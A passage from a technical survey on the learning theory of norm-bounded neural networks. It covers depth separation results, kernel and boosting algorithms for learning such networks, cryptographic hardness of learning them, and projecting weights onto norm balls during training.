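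If they average the squared errors over the cube instead, the denominator d + 1 becomes 3d/2 + 1. The slower rate must come from the proof technique, because an averaged error is easier to reduce than the largest one. For one hidden layer and s < (d+3)/2, they obtain the rate G^(−(s−1)/((d+3)/2−s)) given enough units, and the factor for d = 10 and s = 2 falls to 23. They prove no lower bounds for either kind of network and leave open whether deep networks can do better.

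### Other activation functions

Maiale and colleagues extend the upper and lower bounds of Jiao and colleagues to non-polynomial activations whose slope lies between 0 and 1 almost everywhere. The argument based on the distance to the nearest point needs only an upper bound on complexity, so for s = 1 its exponent carries over to every 1-Lipschitz activation with σ(0) = 0. They also give a version of the upper bound for networks with randomly sampled weights. In some of their rules for combining networks, they infer membership of a norm class from the Lipschitz constant alone. This inference is invalid in general, since the function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1 but norm 2. Jiao and colleagues derive the corresponding rules for ReLU networks from the weights.

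Nakhleh and Nowak compare whole function spaces, using the rescaled activations σ(st)/s from their hull construction. For GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU, these approach the ReLU itself as s grows. Every function with ReLU norm G therefore has GELU norm at most G, so the ReLU approximation rates carry over without a larger norm. From GELU to ReLU, the norm can grow by a factor of order 1.516 to the power k+1, and for ELU, another variant, by a factor proportional to the number of layers. Their equivalence theorem does not cover tanh, for which σ(st)/s shrinks to zero as s grows.

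The range of scales also affects complexity. Nakhleh and Nowak adapt the exponential peeling argument by replacing the infinitely many scales in each layer with a finite grid. For ReLU networks, they need no grid and recover the earlier bound. For a 1-Lipschitz activation such as tanh, each layer adds a term of order ln(kn) under the square root in the bound.

Bounding the weight norm also bounds the metric entropy of the class, which is the logarithm of the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover it. Metric entropy measures how hard it is to reconstruct a function from noisy values, and it can reflect tall, narrow bumps that Rademacher complexity does not. With distance measured by mean squared difference, the entropy of the ReLU class with G = 1 is at most of order (k + ln d)/ε². Networks with one hidden layer already have entropy of at least order ε^(−2d/(d+3)), with a constant that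 depends on d. For d = 10, the exponents of 1/ε in the upper and lower bounds are 2 and 1.54, and the second approaches 2 as d grows.

### In one dimension, depth gains at most a factor of 2

Nakhleh and Nowak prove that depth hardly enlarges the class for ReLU networks with a single input between −1 and 1. Their normalisation limits each first-layer weight and bias to 1. If a deep network represents a function with norm G, a network with one hidden layer can represent the same function with norm at most 2G, however deep the original network is.

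The proof tracks a quantity I(f) that applying a ReLU to f cannot increase. For a function f on this interval, let V(f) be the total change in its slope, which for a piecewise linear function is the sum of the absolute slope changes at its kinks. Let the size of a straight line mx + c be the larger of |m| and |c|. Then I(f) is V(f) plus the sizes of the line f follows as it leaves −1 and the line it follows as it reaches 1.

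A network with one hidden layer can represent f by producing f's starting line, which adds this amount to the norm, and adding one ReLU per kink. The norm of f with one hidden layer is therefore at most I(f).

Applying a ReLU to f never increases I. The ReLU flattens the parts where f is negative. Suppose f dips below zero with slope −a and comes back up through zero with slope b. Between these crossings, the slope of f must change by at least a + b, and after flattening it changes by exactly a + b. If f instead stays negative until the right-hand end, flattening adds a kink of size a, but it removes the slope change after the crossing and the ending line's contribution to I, which together were at least a. The same reasoning works at the left-hand end.

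A line wx + b with |w| and |b| at most 1 has I ≤ 2. A weighted sum of functions with I ≤ 2 also has I ≤ 2 if the l1 norm of the weights is at most 1. Every function of norm 1, at any depth, therefore has I ≤ 2, and its norm with one hidden layer is at most 2. For |x|, I = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, so the norm of |x| is at least 2 on this interval too.

The factor of 2 cannot be improved. For a small positive α, the function α·σ(x + ½) − (1−α)·σ(x − ½) has norm at most 1 with one hidden layer. It rises gently and then falls steeply through zero. Applying another ReLU adds a kink of almost 1 where the function crosses zero, which brings V close to 2. Nakhleh and Nowak conjecture that two hidden layers are enough to give the full one-dimensional class, but this remains open.

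### Why the sawtooth does not contradict this

A well-known argument for depth uses Telgarsky's sawtooth functions. The tent T(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − ½) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying it ten times gives a sawtooth with 512 teeth and 1,023 kinks between 0 and 1. Ten hidden layers of two units each can compute this function, whereas one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units.

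The slopes of this function are ±1,024, so its slope changes by 2,048 at each of these kinks. By the saturation theorem, its norm is at least 1,023 · 1,024, or about a million, at every depth. The weight decay penalty for the ten-layer network is much smaller. Each unit after the first hidden layer has incoming weights 2 and −4, and the sum of all squared weights and biases in the network is 385. This sum grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the path norm multiplies the layers' contributions.

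Scaling the tent down to T/6 gives it a norm of at most 1. Applying T/6 repeatedly then produces no new teeth, because its outputs are too small to reach the falling side of the next tent. The oscillations depend on amplification by a factor of 2 in each layer, and that amplification counts in full toward the function norm.

This limit also applies to networks with many inputs, because restricting such a network to a straight line gives a network with one input. For inputs in the unit ball and first-layer weights of l2 norm at most 1, the slope of a function with norm G can change by at most 2G in total along any line through the centre. A function that equals cos(10πt) along such a line therefore needs a norm of at least 628 at every depth, and doubling the frequency multiplies this lower bound by four.

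With two or more inputs, a second hidden layer does add new functions. A pyramid such as σ(1 − |x₁| − |x₂|) has a small norm with two hidden layers but an infinite norm with one, because the kink of a single first-layer ReLU runs along a whole line, while the pyramid's kinks stop at its base. Nakhleh and Nowak know of few other examples, and it is unknown whether a third hidden layer adds more functions.

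### Functions that three layers learn and two do not

The pyramid's infinite norm applies to exact representation and doesn't determine how large a norm a useful approximation needs. In *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) answer a stronger question about learning. They compare networks of unlimited width with two and three weight matrices, under weight decay. They define R as the smallest sum of squared weights and biases that can represent a function, divided by the number of weight matrices.

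Each input consists of two independent random unit vectors u and v in d dimensions. The label is ψ(√d·u·v), where ψ is a sawtooth with 3d cycles between −1 and 1 and is zero outside this range. The factor √d compensates for the typical size of u·v, which is about 1/√d. Each learner finds a network with an optimal trade-off between squared training loss and R. The theorem holds even if someone who knows the true distribution picks the best trade-off for the two-layer learner.

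When the dimension d is high, the two-layer learner has an expected squared error of at least 0.0001 unless the number of examples is exponential in d. A three-layer learner with a simple rule for choosing the trade-off reaches any error ε with probability 1 − δ using on the order of d¹⁵ ln(1/δ)/ε² examples.

The negative result holds because a two-layer network needs a much larger norm to approximate the target than to fit the training data. By a sampling argument like Maurey's, a two-layer network of norm R can be approximated to accuracy ε by one with about 3R²/ε² units. Daniely had shown that two-layer networks need exponentially many units to approximate functions of this type, so the norm they need must be exponential too. With probability at least one half, however, some two-layer network fits all n examples exactly with a norm of at most 45·n^((d+3)/(d−1)), which is nearly proportional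 to n in high dimensions. A network with an optimal trade-off between norm and training loss cannot have a larger norm than this one, since no network has a lower training loss. Unless n is exponential in d, the learner therefore returns a network whose norm is too small to approximate the target.

In a three-layer network, the first hidden layer can approximate the products in u·v by differences of squares, and the second can apply the sawtooth. The representation cost of this network is of order d^(5/2), and widening the first layer makes the network more accurate without increasing that order. Parkinson and colleagues bound the generalisation gap by a term of order R³√(ln(1/δ)/n), which gives the d¹⁵ in the sample size. They also prove that no reverse separation exists in this setting, since the three-layer learner can learn from polynomially many examples anything that the two-layer learner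 can.

### Why the two results are compatible

The separation between two and three layers under weight decay also holds under the path norm. Nakhleh and Nowak argue that separations of this kind, including the one under weight decay, rely on compounded rescaling across layers. This explains the sawtooth, where the number of layers grows and each one amplifies the signal, but not a separation between two and three layers. Their comparison shows that a network with three weight matrices and cost R has a path norm of at most R^(3/2), apart from lower-order terms for biases in the upper layers. With R of order d^(5/2), the path norm is at most of order d^(15/4), which is polynomial. For two layers, weight decay and the path norm agree up to constants, so the two-layer cost remains exponential.

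If the learner minimises the path norm and clips its predictions to the range from −1 to 1, the mixed-norm complexity bound reduces the number of examples required for the three-layer guarantee from order d¹⁵/ε² to order d^(15/2)/ε², up to the confidence term.

The limit on oscillation along lines does not rule this out either. If we fix u and move v along the direction of u, the target has about 6d kinks, each with a slope change of order d^(3/2). These changes total order d^(5/2), so the oscillation along this line requires only a polynomial budget. The target is hard for two layers because it oscillates in this way for every direction of u. Each unit in a network with one hidden layer varies in a single fixed direction, so the network would need units for a vast number of directions.

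| What grows | Example | Weight decay | Path norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers, with one input | Repeated tent | Cost of the deep network grows linearly with depth | Exponential at every depth |
| Input dimension, with two or three layers | Sawtooth of u·v | Exponential for two layers, polynomial for three | Exponential for two layers, polynomial for three |

Whether depth helps with the repeated tent therefore depends on the norm, while three layers have the advantage for the sawtooth of u·v under both norms. The entropy bounds are compatible with this because they compare rates in ε for a fixed input dimension d and leave out constants that can depend exponentially on d.

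The known separation depends on targets that become steeper as the dimension grows. Parkinson and colleagues describe the problem of proving a separation for targets with a bounded Lipschitz constant as unsolved, and acknowledge that highly oscillatory targets may not resemble practical predictors. They also assume that their learners find an optimal or nearly optimal trade-off between training loss and norm. How actual training dynamics would affect the separation is an open question.

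## Learning the class in polynomial time, and where that becomes impossible

The sample-size guarantees apply to any network in the mixed-norm class, but they don't provide a method for finding a good one. The training loss is non-convex in the weights, and Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that training a network of just three threshold units is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for that task would also give polynomial-time methods for a large family of other problems, for which none is known. Zhang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by not searching over weights.

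Their approach is improper learning, in which the learner may return any function whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the best network in the class. This freedom can make a hard problem easy. Tiegel (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, gives the example of logical formulas that are an OR of three ANDs. Learning them is NP-hard if the learner must return a formula of the same form. But every such formula is equivalent to an AND of three-part ORs, which is easy to learn.

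### The recursive kernel

A kernel is a function K(x, y) that equals the inner product ψ(x)·ψ(y) of some feature vectors, which may have infinitely many coordinates. The recursive kernel starts from the ordinary inner product K₀(x, y) = x·y and repeats one step for each hidden layer:

Kₚ = 1/(2 − Kₚ₋₁).

This step again gives an inner product. For vectors z and z′ of length at most 1, let ψ(z) contain all products of j coordinates of z, each multiplied by 2^(−(j+1)/2), for every j ≥ 0. The products of j coordinates contribute 2^(−(j+1))(z·z′)ʲ to ψ(z)·ψ(z′), and the sum over all j is a geometric series with value 1/(2 − z·z′). Since ψ(z) also has length at most 1, the step can be repeated. After k steps, the feature vector of x is ψₖ(x).

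The learner predicts with v·ψₖ(x), where v has length at most some radius ρ. The best v is a combination of the feature vectors of the training examples, because any component perpendicular to all of them would add length without changing a prediction on the sample. The predictor therefore has the form

f(x) = α₁Kₖ(x₁, x) + … + αₙKₖ(xₙ, x),

and training only has to choose the n numbers αᵢ. It minimises the average loss subject to Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼKₖ(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ ρ². If the loss is convex, this is a convex problem, which standard methods solve in time polynomial in n and d. The practical cost lies in the table of all n² kernel values, which has 3.6 billion entries for 60,000 examples.

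Repeating the step k times has a simple closed form:

Kₖ(x, y) = (k−1)/k + 1/(k(k + 1 − k·x·y)).

If we expand this in powers of x·y, the weight of the j-th power is proportional to (k/(k+1))ʲ for j ≥ 1. Each power has half the weight of the one before when k = 1, and four fifths when k = 4. Adding layers to the kernel therefore only makes the weights of the higher powers fall more slowly. Two inputs with inner product 0.5 have a kernel value of 0.67 for k = 1 and 0.83 for k = 4.

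### Why the class fits inside the kernel's ball

The learner competes with every network in the mixed-norm class if the ball of radius ρ contains the whole class. Suppose the activation has a power series σ(t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂t² + …, and define radii by ρ₀ = B and

ρₚ² = B² · Σⱼ 2^(j+1) βⱼ² ρₚ₋₁^(2j).

The claim is that the sum entering any unit above p hidden layers equals v·ψₚ(x) for some vector v of length at most ρₚ. When p = k, the claim applies to the network's output.

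The case p = 0 is the first layer, where each unit receives w·x and the class limits the l2 norm of w to B. The kernel is based on the same norm, so ρ₀ = B regardless of the number of inputs.

For the step from p−1 to p, take a hidden unit that receives v·z, where z = ψₚ₋₁(x) and v has length at most ρₚ₋₁. Multiplying out (v·z)ʲ gives a sum over all products of j coordinates of z, and ψ(z) contains each of these products. The unit's output σ(v·z) is therefore u·ψ(z), where the entries of u are

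2^((j+1)/2) · βⱼ · (the matching product of j coordinates of v).

Squaring and adding these entries gives ‖u‖₂² = Σⱼ 2^(j+1) βⱼ² ‖v‖₂^(2j). A unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of such outputs, and by the triangle inequality

‖w₁u₁ + … + w_Hu_H‖₂ ≤ (|w₁| + … + |w_H|) · maxᵢ‖uᵢ‖₂ ≤ B · maxᵢ‖uᵢ‖₂ ≤ ρₚ.

This is where the proof uses the l1 bound on the upper layers, and as before it makes the width disappear.

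Functions in the ball are linear in feature vectors of length at most 1, so by the bound for linear predictors, the ball has Rademacher complexity at most ρₖ/√n. On the order of ρₖ² ln(1/δ)/ε² examples are therefore enough to come within ε of the best network with probability 1 − δ. The running time is polynomial in d, 1/ε, ln(1/δ) and ρₖ.

The l2 bound on the first layer also makes the radius independent of the input dimension d. With an l1 first layer, the radius depends on d through the conversion factor √d. For sigmoid networks of this kind, Zhang and colleagues first approximate the network by one with quadratic units. The resulting running time is d raised to the power (kB + B ln(1/ε))^O(k).

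### How large the ball has to be

For the quadratic activation σ(t) = t², only β₂ = 1 is non-zero, so one hidden layer gives

ρ₁ = B · √(8B⁴) = 2√2·B³.

Zhang and colleagues give 2B² in their worked example, but this does not follow from their lemma. A kernel made only for squares, (x·y)², would need a radius of B³. The extra factor of √8 arises because the kernel used here spreads its weight over all powers. With k hidden layers, the radius is (2√2)^(2ᵏ−1) · B^(2ᵏ⁺¹−1). It therefore grows polynomially with B at any fixed depth, but the exponent roughly doubles with each layer.

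Activations shaped like a step or a ReLU require a much larger radius. Zhang and colleagues analyse the smoothed step σ(t) = ½(1 + erf(√π·t)), which rises from 0 to 1 with slope 1 at the centre. For B = 3 and one hidden layer, their bound on the radius is about 10²⁷. Summing the series directly lowers the bound to about 10²³.

| Activation | Hidden layers k | B | Squared radius |
|---|---|---|---|
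| Quadratic | 1 | 2 | 512 |
| Quadratic | 2 | 2 | 8.4 million |
| Quadratic | 3 | 2 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Smoothed step | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Smoothed step | 1 | 2 | 10¹⁹ |
| Smoothed step | 1 | 3 | 10⁴⁶ |

Learning over the class itself takes far fewer examples. After subtracting ½, the smoothed step is an odd function, so peeling adds no factor of 2. With one hidden layer and B = 3, the complexity is at most 9/√n, plus 1.5/√n for the constant ½. About 44,000 examples bring twice this total down to 0.1. For the kernel ball, the same calculation gives about 5 × 10⁴⁸ examples. The ball contains the class along with vastly more functions, and the learner needs enough data to rule those out.

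With separate bounds on the two layers, the output bound only multiplies the radius, while the first-layer bound enters through the power series. Steep hidden units cause almost all of the growth in the radius. If the first-layer norm is 1 and the output norm is 3, the squared radius for the smoothed step is about 9,000 instead of 10⁴⁶.

The theorem's running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε when k and B are held fixed. For the smoothed step with B = 1, adding a second hidden layer gives a radius with more than 2,700 digits. The theorem also requires the series to converge. The logistic sigmoid's power series converges only for |t| < π, which makes ρ₁ infinite once B reaches π/√2, or about 2.2. The ReLU has no power series because of its kink, so Zhang and colleagues use a smoothed version.

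### Why no algorithm can be polynomial in B

A better kernel could reduce these numbers, but Zhang and colleagues prove, under a cryptographic assumption, that no method can make the running time polynomial in both d and B. Their result holds for every nondecreasing activation that approaches 0 at −∞ and 1 at +∞ at a polynomial rate. It also holds for any activation σ, such as the ReLU, for which σ(t) − σ(t−1) has these properties.

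The proof hides a hard classification problem in a network with one hidden layer. A halfspace is the set of points that satisfy one linear inequality. An intersection of T halfspaces labels a point plus if the point satisfies all T inequalities, and minus otherwise. Let the inputs have coordinates 1 or −1, and let the inequalities be

wₜ·x − bₜ − ½ > 0,

with integer weights wₜ and offsets bₜ whose total size is at most polynomial in d. The left side is an integer minus ½, so it is either at least ½ or at most −½. Now consider the ReLU network

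f(x) = 1 − 4·Σₜ σ(½ + bₜ − wₜ·x).

If x satisfies every inequality, every ReLU outputs 0 and f(x) = 1. If x violates at least one, the corresponding ReLU outputs at least ½, so f(x) ≤ −1.

We handle the constants and the input scaling as for any network with biases, so that the network meets the conditions of the class. The output weights then have an l1 norm of 4T + 1, and every first-layer row has an l2 norm polynomial in d. If T is polynomial in d, so is B.

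This network has a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf(x)), of zero on every example. A learner that comes within ε of the best network therefore returns a function with expected hinge loss at most ε. Since the hinge loss is at least 1 on every mistake, the sign of this function is wrong with probability at most ε. If the learner ran in time polynomial in d and B, it would therefore learn intersections of halfspaces in polynomial time. Klivans and Sherstov proved in 2006 that, if certain lattice problems are hard, no algorithm can do this for T = dᶜ, whatever the constant c > 0. Their theorem also covers improper learners, which may return any function.

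For sigmoid-like activations, the proof uses steep units that come within 1/(4T) of 0 or 1, and the steepness required is polynomial in d. Quadratic activations do not have this sigmoid shape, so the kernel method can be polynomial in B for them.

Tiegel explains that the 2006 result uses the fact that intersections of halfspaces can express the decryption rule of an encryption scheme due to Regev. The scheme is public-key, so anyone can encrypt random bits and produce unlimited examples of encrypted messages labelled with their bits. A learner that predicted the labels of new messages would break the scheme. Breaking it would give an efficient way to find approximately shortest vectors in a high-dimensional lattice, a regular grid of points. All known algorithms for this problem, including quantum ones, take time exponential in the lattice's dimension.

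*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) notes that hardness results for learning reasonable classes need unproven assumptions at least as strong as P ≠ NP. Cryptographic assumptions are stronger, and they imply that the network is hard to learn not only in the worst case but also when it is drawn at random from a known distribution. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) shows that NP-hardness is enough for some lower bounds on learning time, provided that the bounds also account for the number of examples the learner uses.

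### How small the norms can be in a hard problem

Neyshabur and colleagues use the same reduction for networks with l1 bounds on both layers, and track how large the norms must be. Their halfspaces have the form w·x > 0, where every weight is 1 or −1, so each hidden unit has an l1 norm of about d. On integers, σ(t) − σ(t−1) is 1 for t ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise, so two ReLUs are enough to test one inequality. The network printed in the paper adds up the results, so it outputs s, the number of inequalities that x satisfies. Since s is never negative, the network still needs an offset. If there are T inequalities, 2s − (2T−1) is 1 when all of them hold and at most −1 otherwise. This correction changes the norms only by a constant factor.

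The product of the layer norms is then of order dT. For T = dᶜ, the lattice assumption rules out efficient learning once the product reaches d^(1+c). If we instead assume that it is hard to recognise when random constraint problems have no solution, T can grow arbitrarily slowly, and efficient learning is impossible for any product that grows faster than d. The mixed-norm class has the same threshold, because the first-layer rows have an l2 norm of about d after the inputs are scaled to length 1. Neyshabur and colleagues leave open whether the class is learnable in time polynomial in d when the product grows more slowly than d. They also extend the hardness result to two-layer networks under weight decay.

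Both classes are convex sets of functions, but this does not make them easy to learn. A greedy algorithm could build a predictor by adding, at each step, the hidden unit that best corrects the current errors. Each step requires finding the best single ReLU for arbitrary targets, which is itself a non-convex problem.

Tiegel shows that if the lattice problems take exponential time, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn intersections of T halfspaces once T grows faster than log log d. Even a narrow hidden layer of threshold units can therefore be hard to learn. For two halfspaces, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm that works for all input distributions, or any evidence that none exists.

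*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that nobody trains networks on encrypted messages, and interprets the theorem as a statement about learning without assumptions on the data. However, simple inputs alone do not make learning easy. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that ReLU networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn even when the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, again assuming that lattice problems are hard. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) proves hardness for two hidden layers with weights of polynomial size, even when the labels contain no noise. A positive result that covers large norms must therefore assume something about the network that produces the labels, or about how the labels relate to the inputs.

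### Random targets and least squares

The kernel method returns a function that is generally not a network in the class. In the paper on random initialization, Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that returns a network in the class. It also allows any L-Lipschitz loss, including non-convex ones, but the activation must be 1-Lipschitz with values between −1 and 1.

The algorithm first draws a small subsample of N = 2/ε² points from the training set. By the Rademacher bound, the average loss on the subsample is close to the average loss on the full training set for all networks in the class at once. The subsample loss depends only on a network's outputs at these N points, so the algorithm guesses the best network's outputs instead of searching for its weights.

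For a linear predictor, the algorithm draws a target vector u at random, with each entry between −B and B, and then finds the allowed weights whose outputs are closest to u in squared distance. If every entry of u is within εB/2 of the best predictor's output, the fitted predictor's outputs differ from the best ones by at most εB in root mean square. The probability of a draw this close is at least (ε/4)ᴺ, which is tiny but does not depend on d or n. Repeating the draw enough times and keeping the best result is likely to succeed.

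With hidden layers, the algorithm builds about 1/ε² subnetworks in the same way, which is enough by the Maurey lemma. It then fits the output weights to another random target, subject to the l1 bound. With high probability, the training loss exceeds the best in the class by at most (2k + 11)·ε·L·Bᵏ⁺¹.

A round succeeds only if all its random targets happen to be good at once, so the number of rounds needed is enormous. For one hidden layer, B = L = 1 and an excess loss of 0.1, the guarantee requires ε = 1/130. The subsample then has 33,800 points, the network has 16,900 hidden units, and the required number of rounds has about 1.5 billion digits. The running time is polynomial in n and d only because this number does not depend on them. Each round can also use gradient descent to improve its network before the final comparison, without weakening the guarantee.

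### Boosting when the data have a margin

The same paper avoids much of this computation when some network f* in the class classifies every example correctly with margin γ. The BoostNet algorithm assumes that σ is odd and builds a network with k hidden layers one top-level unit at a time, using networks with k−1 hidden layers as building blocks.

A useful building block always exists. Give the examples any non-negative weights α₁, …, αₙ that add up to 1. Because f* has margin γ on every example, the weighted average of yᵢf*(xᵢ) is at least γ. If f* = Σⱼ wⱼσ(fⱼ), this average equals

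Σⱼ wⱼ · Σᵢ αᵢyᵢσ(fⱼ(xᵢ)) ≥ γ.

The l1 norm of the output weights is at most B, so at least one of the inner sums has absolute value γ/B or more. If that sum is negative, replacing fⱼ with −fⱼ makes it positive, since σ is odd. So for any weighting of the examples, some shallower network beats random guessing by at least γ/B.

BoostNet uses the random-target algorithm to find a network with at least half this advantage. AdaBoost then increases the weights of the examples the current combination misclassifies, and the process repeats. After 16B² ln(n+1)/γ² rounds, the combined network has a margin of at least γ/16 on every training example, and its output weights satisfy the l1 bound after rescaling. For B = 10, γ = 1 and 25,000 examples, this takes about 16,200 rounds, each adding a hidden unit.

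The random-target algorithm now only has to reach a fixed accuracy of about γ/(2B), whatever final error ε the user wants, so the number of examples and the running time grow only polynomially in 1/ε. The dependence on 1/γ is still exponential. It cannot be made polynomial under the cryptographic assumption, because dividing the network from the halfspace construction by its norms gives a network with B = 2 and a margin of one over a polynomial in d.

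If each label is wrong with some fixed probability below ½, no network separates the observed data, so BoostNet cannot run on them directly. For the erf activation, Zhang and colleagues first train the recursive kernel method, an improper learner, on the noisy labels. With enough data, the resulting classifier will probably label every example in a fresh sample correctly. BoostNet, a proper learner, then trains on this relabelled sample and returns a network.

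### Two experiments from 2015

Zhang and colleagues tested the recursive kernel on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, and on three harder versions with rotated digits, image backgrounds, or both. Each version had 10,000 training and 50,000 test images. They straightened, centred and normalised the images and set the radius to 100. The perceptron had one hidden layer of 500 units, and LeNet5 is a convolutional network.

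| Error rate on | Kernel, k = 1 | Kernel, k = 4 | Perceptron | LeNet5 | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic digits | 3.31% | 3.08% | 4.98% | 2.08% | 9.53% |
| Rotated digits | 9.71% | 8.78% | 14.72% | 9.27% | 46.01% |
| Image backgrounds | 22.39% | 22.13% | 28.68% | 9.35% | 28.05% |
| Both changes | 53.72% | 52.94% | 63.91% | 32.36% | 66.93% |

The kernel made fewer errors than the fully connected network on all four versions. LeNet5 made far fewer errors than either on the two versions with backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues attribute its advantage to the prior knowledge about images built into its convolutions and pooling.

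They also regard the small improvement from k = 1 to k = 4, between 0.2 and 0.9 percentage points, as a natural benefit of learning a deeper network. The kernel's closed form suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the four-layer version just gives more weight to higher powers of x·y. A radius of 100 is also far too small for the theorem to guarantee that the method competes with deep networks of substantial norm. For quadratic units, this radius covers B up to 3.3 with one hidden layer, but only 0.7 with four. The table is therefore weak evidence about the theorem's guarantee, although it is good evidence that this kernel suited digit images.

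The BoostNet experiment used noisy parity, a standard hard problem in learning theory. Each input had 50 random coordinates of 1 or −1. The label was the product of p unknown coordinates, flipped with probability 0.1, so no predictor can have an error below 10%. For p = 2, both BoostNet and ordinary backpropagation learned the rule with a few hidden units. For p = 5, BoostNet learned it with about 50 hidden units, while backpropagation did no better than guessing.

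This experiment's settings were far from those in the theorems. BoostNet used subsamples of ten points and a single random target per building block, and the margin assumption could not hold because the labels were noisy. Its success with so few units suggests that the worst-case bounds are very pessimistic for this problem, as Zhang and colleagues suspected. The failure of backpropagation is narrower evidence, because they tried only one optimisation method and one initialisation scheme, with ten runs of each.

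### Later algorithms for ReLU and sigmoid networks

Goel, Kanade and colleagues (2016) extend the kernel method to the exact ReLU in *Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time*. They study the same mixed-norm class, but also limit the sum entering each hidden unit to M. They approximate the activation by a polynomial on the range of values that can occur, instead of expanding it in a power series. Replacing every unit by its polynomial changes the output only slightly, because the l1 bounds limit how much the errors grow from layer to layer. The power-series argument then applies to the polynomial network.

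The running time depends on how well polynomials can approximate the activation function. On the interval from −1 to 1, approximating the ReLU to accuracy ε requires a polynomial of degree about 1/ε, whose squared coefficients add up to as much as 2^O(1/ε). The logistic sigmoid is smooth, so a degree of about ln(1/ε) is enough, and the squared coefficients add up to at most a power of 1/ε.

The table gives running times for networks whose units have incoming l2 norms of at most 1, with inputs of length 1. Each running time also contains a factor polynomial in d.

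| Networks | Running time |
|---|---|
| A single ReLU | 2^O(1/ε) |
| One hidden layer of H ReLUs | 2^O(√H/ε) |
| One hidden layer of H sigmoids | Polynomial in H and 1/ε |

The √H appears because output weights with l2 norm 1 can have an l1 norm of √H. The result for sigmoids does not contradict the hardness theorem, because hidden units with norm 1 cannot be steep enough to approximate the halfspaces. As in the power-series bound for the smoothed step, the bound grows only polynomially with the size of the output weights.

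For deep ReLU networks in the mixed-norm class with B ≥ 1, the sums entering hidden units can reach Bᵏ. With a 1-Lipschitz loss, the general theorem of Goel and colleagues then gives a running time of about 2 to the power (2kB²ᵏ/ε)ᵏ. With two hidden layers, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 2¹⁶⁰⁰. The method is polynomial in the input dimension but impractical, even for networks with small norms.

The Euclidean norm of the inputs also matters. Goel and colleagues show that even one ReLU is hard to learn in their setting, where the learner must rarely predict a positive value when the label is zero, if the inputs are arbitrary strings of d zeros and ones, whose norm can be as large as √d. An algorithm for this task that runs in time polynomial in d at every fixed accuracy would also learn sparse parities with noise, the kind of problem used in the BoostNet experiment.

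Goel and Klivans (2017), in *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time*, added a non-linear output. Their Alphatron algorithm learns networks in which one layer of sigmoids with unit-norm weights feeds into any non-decreasing Lipschitz output activation. It works for every input distribution on the unit ball. Alphatron combines a kernel with a simple iterative update, so it doesn't have to solve the general convex program that the recursive kernel method uses.

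*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that new examples come from the training distribution. The learner sees labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs. It either returns a predictor with a guarantee on the test distribution or rejects because it has detected a shift. The guarantee allows for the lowest combined error that a single network can achieve on the two distributions, since no learner could detect a change in the labels from inputs alone. To check for a shift, the learner uses a kernel to build features from both samples and compares how these features vary in each.

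Chandrasekaran and colleagues learn sigmoid networks with k hidden layers and constant norm bounds in time polynomial in d times 2 to the power O((ln(1/ε))ᵏ), which is polynomial in 1/ε only when k = 1. The training inputs must be bounded and satisfy a condition that keeps rare extreme values from dominating polynomials of the inputs. For bounded inputs, these running times match the best known in early 2025 for ordinary learning without a distribution shift, so the additional guarantee does not make the known algorithms substantially slower.

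## Keeping weights within the bounds during training

In practice, people train networks by gradient descent rather than the polynomial-time algorithms above, so the training procedure has to impose the norm bounds separately.

### Penalties, hard constraints and normalised weights

A penalty, such as weight decay, adds λ times a norm of the weights to the training loss, which discourages large weights without forbidding them. A hard constraint fixes the limit B in advance, and after each gradient step a projection moves any weights that exceed it back into the allowed set. A normalised architecture stores unrestricted parameters and rescales them each time it computes an output, so the weights it uses always satisfy the bound.

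For linear models with a convex loss, penalties and constraints lead to the same solutions, because each penalty strength λ corresponds to some bound B. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020) explain in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* why this equivalence fails for deep networks. It holds at stationary points of the penalised loss, but people usually stop training when accuracy levels off. In two networks that Gouk et al. trained with a penalty, the loss was still falling at that point or settled much later. A penalty therefore doesn't guarantee any particular bound, whereas projecting the weights guarantees the bound whenever training stops.

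Normalising a row of weights changes its gradient. Suppose the stored row is (3, 4) and the network uses (0.6, 0.8), which has l2 norm 1. If the gradient with respect to the used weights is (1, 0), the chain rule gives (0.128, −0.096) for the stored ones. It removes the component along the row and divides the rest by the row's length, 5. Gradient steps can therefore turn the row but not lengthen the weights in use, and long stored rows turn slowly. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, note that differentiating through the normalisation can hurt training in toy examples, although standard software usually does so for spectral norms.

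Some normalised architectures fix each hidden layer's norm at exactly c instead of at most c. Xu and Wang show that this excludes no ReLU networks. If a layer's norm is below c, we can multiply its weights and biases by the factor that raises the norm to c, then divide the next layer's weights, but not its biases, by the same factor without changing the network's output.

### Projecting onto an l1 ball

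The l1 ball of radius r contains all vectors with l1 norm at most r. To find the point in it closest to a vector v outside it, in l2 distance:

1. Sort the absolute values of the entries so that a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … ≥ aₘ.
2. For each j, compute θⱼ = (a₁ + … + aⱼ − r)/j. Take the largest j with aⱼ > θⱼ, and let θ be its θⱼ.
3. Move every entry towards zero by θ, and set it to zero if its absolute value is below θ.

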